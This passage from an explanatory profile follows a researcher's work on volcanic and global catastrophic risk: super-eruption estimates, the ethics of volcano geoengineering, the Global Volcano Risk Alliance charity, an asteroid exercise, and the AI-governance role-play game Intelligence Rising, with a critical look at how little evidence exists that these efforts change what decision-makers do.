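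The case for eruptions as an existential risk is much weaker. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supervolcano in the next century at about 1 in 10,000, which is well over a thousand times smaller than one in six. Cassidy and Mani first set out their ideas in 2021 on an online forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They thought Ord might have underestimated the danger but did not offer a number of their own. Ord replied that an eruption was unlikely to cause extinction directly, so the risk depended mostly on how likely an eruption of a given size was to bring down civilisation and how likely civilisation was to recover.

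Cassidy liked this way of breaking up the problem at the time, but he later grew sceptical of such estimates. When another writer on the forum calculated that the risk of extinction from super-eruptions was very low, Cassidy agreed that it was "extremely extremely low" for eruptions on their own. If super-eruptions happen about every 17,000 years, humans have lived through roughly eighteen of them in 300,000 years. But he objected to the calculation, which relied on one climate-modelling paper suggesting that cooling might never exceed about 1.5°C, because a very large release of sulphur forms bigger droplets, which limits the cooling. He replied that scientists understand droplet size poorly and that some records of past climate suggest greater cooling after smaller eruptions.

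His main argument is that eruptions could make other dangers worse. For example, a world short of food would be more likely to go to war and less able to deal with a pandemic. He also points out that humanity's long survival is little evidence that civilisation would survive a super-eruption, because the last one, in New Zealand about 26,000 years ago, came long before civilisation existed. This is a reasonable argument for taking the indirect risk seriously, but it leaves the size of that risk unknown. If, as Cassidy thinks, Ord's numbers mean very little in the real world, it is hard to see how anyone could compare volcanoes with other existential risks. The *Four New Horsemen* review says that a super-eruption could at worst end in irreversible collapse or extinction, but it cites Ord for this, so it adds little independent support.

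Cassidy and Mani had hoped to measure the global risk from large eruptions. They won funding for the project through a competition, but the funder, the FTX Foundation, collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before they received any money. Cassidy has since written that effective altruist funders were not interested in similar proposals. He thinks an eruption that threatened billions of people's livelihoods would be reason enough to act, even if it posed no risk of extinction.

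### Should anyone try to change an eruption?

The most speculative of the 2022 proposals was to intervene in volcanoes directly. Mani and Cassidy examined it with Anders Sandberg, who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on existential risk. *The Ethics of Volcano Geoengineering* (2023) defines the practice as altering volcanoes or eruptions, either to exploit them or to reduce the risk they pose. It could mean releasing pressure from underground magma or removing droplets from the stratosphere after an eruption.

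They first argue that intervening in volcanoes may be feasible. People have already reached the plumbing of volcanoes, sometimes by accident, although many volcanologists insist that nobody can do much about the hazard itself. Cassidy says that crews looking for geothermal energy have drilled into magma about four times with limited harm. Economic and political pressures may also make interventions more common, so it would be better to test the methods and agree on rules beforehand.

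The case against volcano geoengineering is that a mistake could be disastrous. An intervention that only delayed an eruption might make it more violent. Intervening also raises questions of justice, because the people living around a volcano would bear most of the risk of an attempt meant to protect everyone else, and some communities hold their volcanoes sacred. The paper also considers military uses. In a conference abstract with the same title, Mani, Cassidy and Sandberg (2023) concluded that the risks and uncertainties were too great to justify volcano geoengineering in the short term, but that there was a strong ethical case for researching whether it could ever be safe and effective.

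That conclusion depends on keeping research separate from use. This is easy in a laboratory or a computer model but harder at a real volcano, where drilling into magma to study it is already a small intervention. The rules proposed in the paper would therefore have to cover experiments as well.

David Denkenberger raised a more practical objection in the replies to the 2021 forum post. He had compared 64 ways to prevent or weaken super-eruptions and favoured piling soil on top of the volcano, but he said that preparing to scale up resilient foods would be safer and more cost-effective. People could still produce these foods if sunlight or temperatures fell sharply, and they would also help after a nuclear war or an asteroid impact. Cassidy agreed completely. By 2025 he thought that removing droplets from the stratosphere might be the most fruitful line of research on intervention.

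### The Global Volcano Risk Alliance

Cassidy and Mani founded the Global Volcano Risk Alliance after their *Nature* comment drew interest from other volcanologists but there was no organisation to coordinate them. In *The Global Volcano Risk Alliance Charity*, they say that it aims to improve understanding, monitoring and preparedness internationally, and to make communities near volcanoes safer. The Charity Commission's register entry for England and Wales, *Global Volcano Risk Alliance*, dates the charity's registration to 18 February 2025 and lists workshops, scenario exercises, teaching, grants and research among its activities.

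Most public information about its achievements comes from the charity itself. In *Introducing: the Global Volcano Risk Alliance charity* (2025), an appeal for donors and collaborators, Cassidy wrote that it had raised over £92,000, including support in kind. He also reported that the UN disaster reduction office had featured its policy brief on global volcanic risk in the 2025 *Global Assessment Report*. This suggests that the brief reached the right readers, but it doesn't show that any government changed its plans.

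The charity's first pilot project took place in North Sulawesi, Indonesia. The Global Volcano Risk Alliance (2025) reported that Cassidy and his team had installed low-cost seismometers in two schools and taught more than 300 students. Cassidy called the pilot successful, but neither account gives test scores or any other measure of what the students learned.

The charity sought £85,400 for 2026: £35,000 to expand the Indonesian schools programme, £23,300 for running costs and a co-founder's part-time salary, £15,000 to assess volcano monitoring and preparedness in Bolivia, £11,000 for a policy event for UN missions in Geneva, and a small sum for scenario exercises and reports. It had already secured £3,000 of the money for Bolivia through a travel grant.

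In May 2026 the Charity Commission still marked the charity as "Recently registered". As of late 2026, the charity does not appear to have published any results from that year's programme or said how much of the £85,400 it had raised.

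## Role-play and scenarios for AI and other global risks

Mani came to CSER to find out which methods and messages help policymakers, industry and the public understand a rare, extreme risk and act on it. Understanding of such a risk is harder to test than knowledge of a local volcano. On St Vincent she could set a quiz with right answers because volcanologists know what a lahar is and how it behaves. No one knows how AI will develop over the next fifteen years, so someone who leaves a game more worried about an AI race may have learned something true or just absorbed the designers' opinions.

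Measuring whether people act on what they learn is even harder. A researcher can ask households near La Soufrière whether they have an evacuation plan, and an eruption will eventually test it. A minister who played a game about AI in 2022 might back a new law in 2025 for many other reasons, and there are too few ministers to compare the players with a similar group who never played. Nobody could confirm that the law had prevented a catastrophe, even if it had.

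History offers little guidance on global catastrophes. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, use the death of at least 10% of the world's population as one threshold for such an event. COVID-19, with about seven million recorded deaths, killed less than a hundredth of that number, and the 1918 influenza pandemic killed at most 5.4% of the population at the time. The Black Death passed the threshold, but it offers little guidance on how to warn a modern government about AI.

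### How *Intelligence Rising* works

Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, had the idea for the game after visiting Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, he joined a three-person role-play there about the future of AI, "which did not end well". He then developed his own version with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, and by early 2020 they had run more than 30 events for groups of 3 to 70 people.

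The early games had few rules. In one, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. Its story ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income that kept most people content, and reports that someone had built artificial general intelligence. Sources in the story were between 25% and 75% confident that it was safe.

The later versions are more structured. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a typical game with four teams, representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Players may take the roles of elected leaders, their AI advisers, or a technology firm's chief executive and senior staff, and they try to behave as those people would.

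Each round covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, from negotiating a treaty to spying on a rival. It also divides its research effort across a technology tree, a chart on which earlier advances unlock later ones. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and they can keep some choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes using dice, and describes the new state of the world. A standard session takes about four hours and usually covers ten to fourteen years, or five to seven rounds.

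In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox argue that role-play suits this subject because the future of AI depends on how rivals react to one another, and nobody can list all their options in advance. They cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which people predicted the decisions made in real conflicts. People who only imagined themselves in someone else's position predicted badly, but groups who acted out the roles together did much better. This is good evidence for role-play as a method, but those researchers could compare the predictions with what had happened, while most of the period covered by *Intelligence Rising* is still in the future.

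CSER gives the game three purposes: to make "radically transformative" AI and its risks feel more plausible, to teach players what researchers have learned about governing AI, and to study how players think about the problem. Radically transformative AI means AI that could irreversibly change most important parts of life. A vivid game can also make an unlikely future feel plausible, so the first purpose needs care. The designers made AI advance faster than they expected so that players would consider the possibility. They later found that this pace was closer to what happened than the one they had expected.

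The length is also a problem because the game is intended for decision-makers, and few ministers or chief executives can spare even three hours. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten the game and that "it just doesn't work", although an abbreviated version takes about three hours.

### Mani's part in the game

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) lists Mani among the contributors to the online version of *Intelligence Rising*, developed when COVID-19 stopped people from meeting. She did not invent the game and was not an author of the 2020 paper. The developers brought in experts on risk communication and game design, and Mani was presumably one of the risk communication experts. They simplified the technology tree and set conditions under which a team could win or everyone could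 lose. They also added "concerns", harmful effects of AI that players could try to reduce.

She was mainly interested in whether the game worked. In November 2020 she told CSER that she was asking how well it engaged players and whether it changed their decisions, but she gave no results.

The team evaluates the game by surveying players before and after a session, observing them during play and asking facilitators for their assessments. CSER said on its page about the game that publications based on this work would appear shortly. In 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues cited a separate, forthcoming study by Mani and others that used surveys and interviews. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the same paper, still described the evaluation as forthcoming.

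As of late 2026, six years after she began asking whether the game changes decisions, Mani does not appear to have published an answer. This gap is striking because she entered the field in response to people using creative methods without evidence. There may be good reasons for the delay, such as small groups of players and a game that kept changing, but neither she nor her colleagues have explained it publicly. Meanwhile, AI companies, insurers, think tanks and universities have hosted sessions of the game.

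### What 43 games can show

The best published evidence on *Intelligence Rising* comes from the people who run it. Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher drew on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, that they had facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024. Alexander Saeri, the only author who was not a facilitator, led the process. Each facilitator separately wrote down what lessons decision-makers needed to hear, what patterns recurred in the games and how his own views had changed. The three then worked together to group their answers. They had filled in a standard report after only 17 of the games, so they relied heavily on memory.

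In the games, companies tended to race each other, promising governments that they were being careful while often neglecting safety in private. Teams frequently stole AI models or research secrets, and the victims sometimes found out only near the end. A country about to lose the race might attack the leader to stop it from using its most advanced system. Games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

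These observations can help planners find dangers they might otherwise overlook, but they are much weaker as forecasts of what governments will do. For example, the facilitators noticed that players representing China took AI safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States. But most players came from Europe or North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The pattern is therefore better evidence of how Western players imagine the Chinese government than of how that government would act.

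The players were also unusually interested in AI. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and all five conference games were for effective altruists, many of whom already worry about AI risk. Even if such people enjoy discussing AI safety for four hours, a busy or sceptical official might not.

The facilitators did form impressions of how well the game engages people, which was Mani's first question. They found players more attentive and creative in person than online, where email distracted them and debate within teams was harder. They also thought the game could greatly change what players believed about AI. In the first rounds, players mostly worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and later they turned to catastrophic risks. However, the technology becomes more powerful with every round, so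 players have to deal with bigger dangers whether or not they have changed their minds about the real world.

The paper offers no evidence on her second question, about decisions. Its authors did not check whether players later changed a policy, a budget or a research plan at work. They acknowledge that they helped to design the game, ran it, sometimes for a fee, and then judged how it had gone. They describe their findings about players' beliefs as impressions formed during and immediately after games, and leave the more rigorous assessment to the study that Mani has yet to publish.

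### An imaginary asteroid

At the 7th Planetary Defense Conference in April 2021, participants spent four days working through a fictional asteroid threat. On the first day, they learned that the asteroid might hit anywhere on Earth in about six months. On the second, experts discussed ways to deflect it or break it up. By the third day an impact was certain, and the predicted area eventually narrowed to the region where Germany, Austria and the Czech Republic meet. Ten disaster specialists from institutions including CSER discussed how to protect the public, and Mani co-wrote an article on the lessons.

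Much of the difficulty was not knowing where the asteroid would land. An early forecast might cover a strip of 100 by 1,000 kilometres, while the impact itself might affect only 10 by 10 kilometres. Officials could not evacuate an area a thousand times larger than the danger zone, so they would have to wait for a better forecast, perhaps for months, while dealing with frightened people, false rumours and exhausted staff.

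Mani and her co-authors recommended asking vulnerable groups well in advance what would make it hard for them to leave, since a farmer with a large herd and a patient in hospital need different help. They also said governments should announce plans for rebuilding before the impact, so that people about to lose their homes know they will have support. To counter false information, they favoured "pre-bunking", or teaching people to recognise manipulative techniques before they encounter them. They thought a single outreach session might not be enough, and compared outreach to first aid training, which people often have to repeat every three years.

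This is sensible advice, but much of it came from research on earlier disasters, and the exercise did not test whether any of it would work for an asteroid. The location also made the task easier, because European countries already share rescue teams and equipment through a joint civil protection scheme. Mani and her co-authors questioned whether other parts of the world could cope equally well.

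They also warned that exercises often lead to little action. In 2016, the British government rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and in 2019 Johns Hopkins University ran Event 201, a simulation of a coronavirus pandemic. Planners did not adopt many of the recommendations from such exercises. Participants may understand a danger but lack the money or authority to act. So even if surveys showed that *Intelligence Rising* taught players a great deal, Mani would need separate evidence that they had acted on what they learned.

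### Biosecurity and other scenarios

Mani has also used scenarios to explore possible futures in biosecurity, the effort to protect people, animals and crops from dangerous organisms. Her biography as a CSER research associate mentions these exercises but does not describe the scenarios or the participants, and she does not appear to have published any results from them.

In a review, Mani and her CSER colleague Lalitha Sundaram point out that a disease of crops or livestock could be catastrophic for humans if it caused food systems to collapse. They also question the common assumption that a biological catastrophe must be sudden, and mention work at CSER on whether chronic diseases that spread between people could ever qualify as one. Role-play scenarios might need to include both possibilities, which an exercise about a fast-moving pandemic would miss.

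Mani has also written a chapter with Rick Davies, SJ Beard and Tom Hobson on ParEvo, a method that lets groups explore alternative futures together. Her University of Cambridge profile also lists horizon scanning among her methods. In a horizon scan, researchers look systematically for early signs of new threats or opportunities, usually by collecting suggestions from many experts and then ranking them. She does not appear to have published a horizon scan of her own.

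### Public perceptions and Mani's views on AI

Mani does not appear to have published a study of public perceptions of global catastrophic risks, although in 2020 she called such research an essential first step. Without one, it is hard to say whether people ignore these risks because they have not heard of them, do not believe in them or feel unable to do anything about them. Each reason would call for a different message.

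When CSER asked her in November 2020 about humanity's main challenges, she put the climate crisis first. She wanted the public conversation to move on from whether climate change was real to what people should do about it. The difficulty, she said, was getting people to recognise the effects of their actions when the harm occurred on the other side of the world or out of sight in the oceans and atmosphere. She did not mention AI, but this was two years before ChatGPT came out, and she may rank the risks differently now.

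Her later statements on AI are mostly in joint publications. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025), which she wrote with eleven co-authors, treats advanced AI as a hazard that, unlike an asteroid, arises from within the global economy and politics. They write that companies keep building more powerful models despite concerns about the effects, largely because of economic and geopolitical pressure. They also argue that AI could contribute to a catastrophe well before it matches human abilities in general, for instance by destabilising societies or by making biological and nuclear risks worse. Mani similarly argues that the damage from volcanoes depends heavily on the systems around the hazard.

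In the 2025 review, Sundaram and Mani include AI among the main subjects of existential risk research. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another CSER researcher, who thinks eruptions and asteroids have low existential potential, but that AI's potential is more uncertain and this uncertainty justifies work on prevention. They also report, without endorsing it, Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. They note criticism that such estimates are subjective and could lead governments to neglect some risks.

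Their example of a neglected risk, large eruptions, is a poor one because they compare Cassidy and Mani's estimate of the chance of a large eruption with Ord's estimate of the chance that such an eruption will destroy humanity's prospects.

Mani does not appear to have published a personal position on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Her work on *Intelligence Rising* is not evidence of one, since she was studying whether a game gets people to discuss AI safety and ethics.
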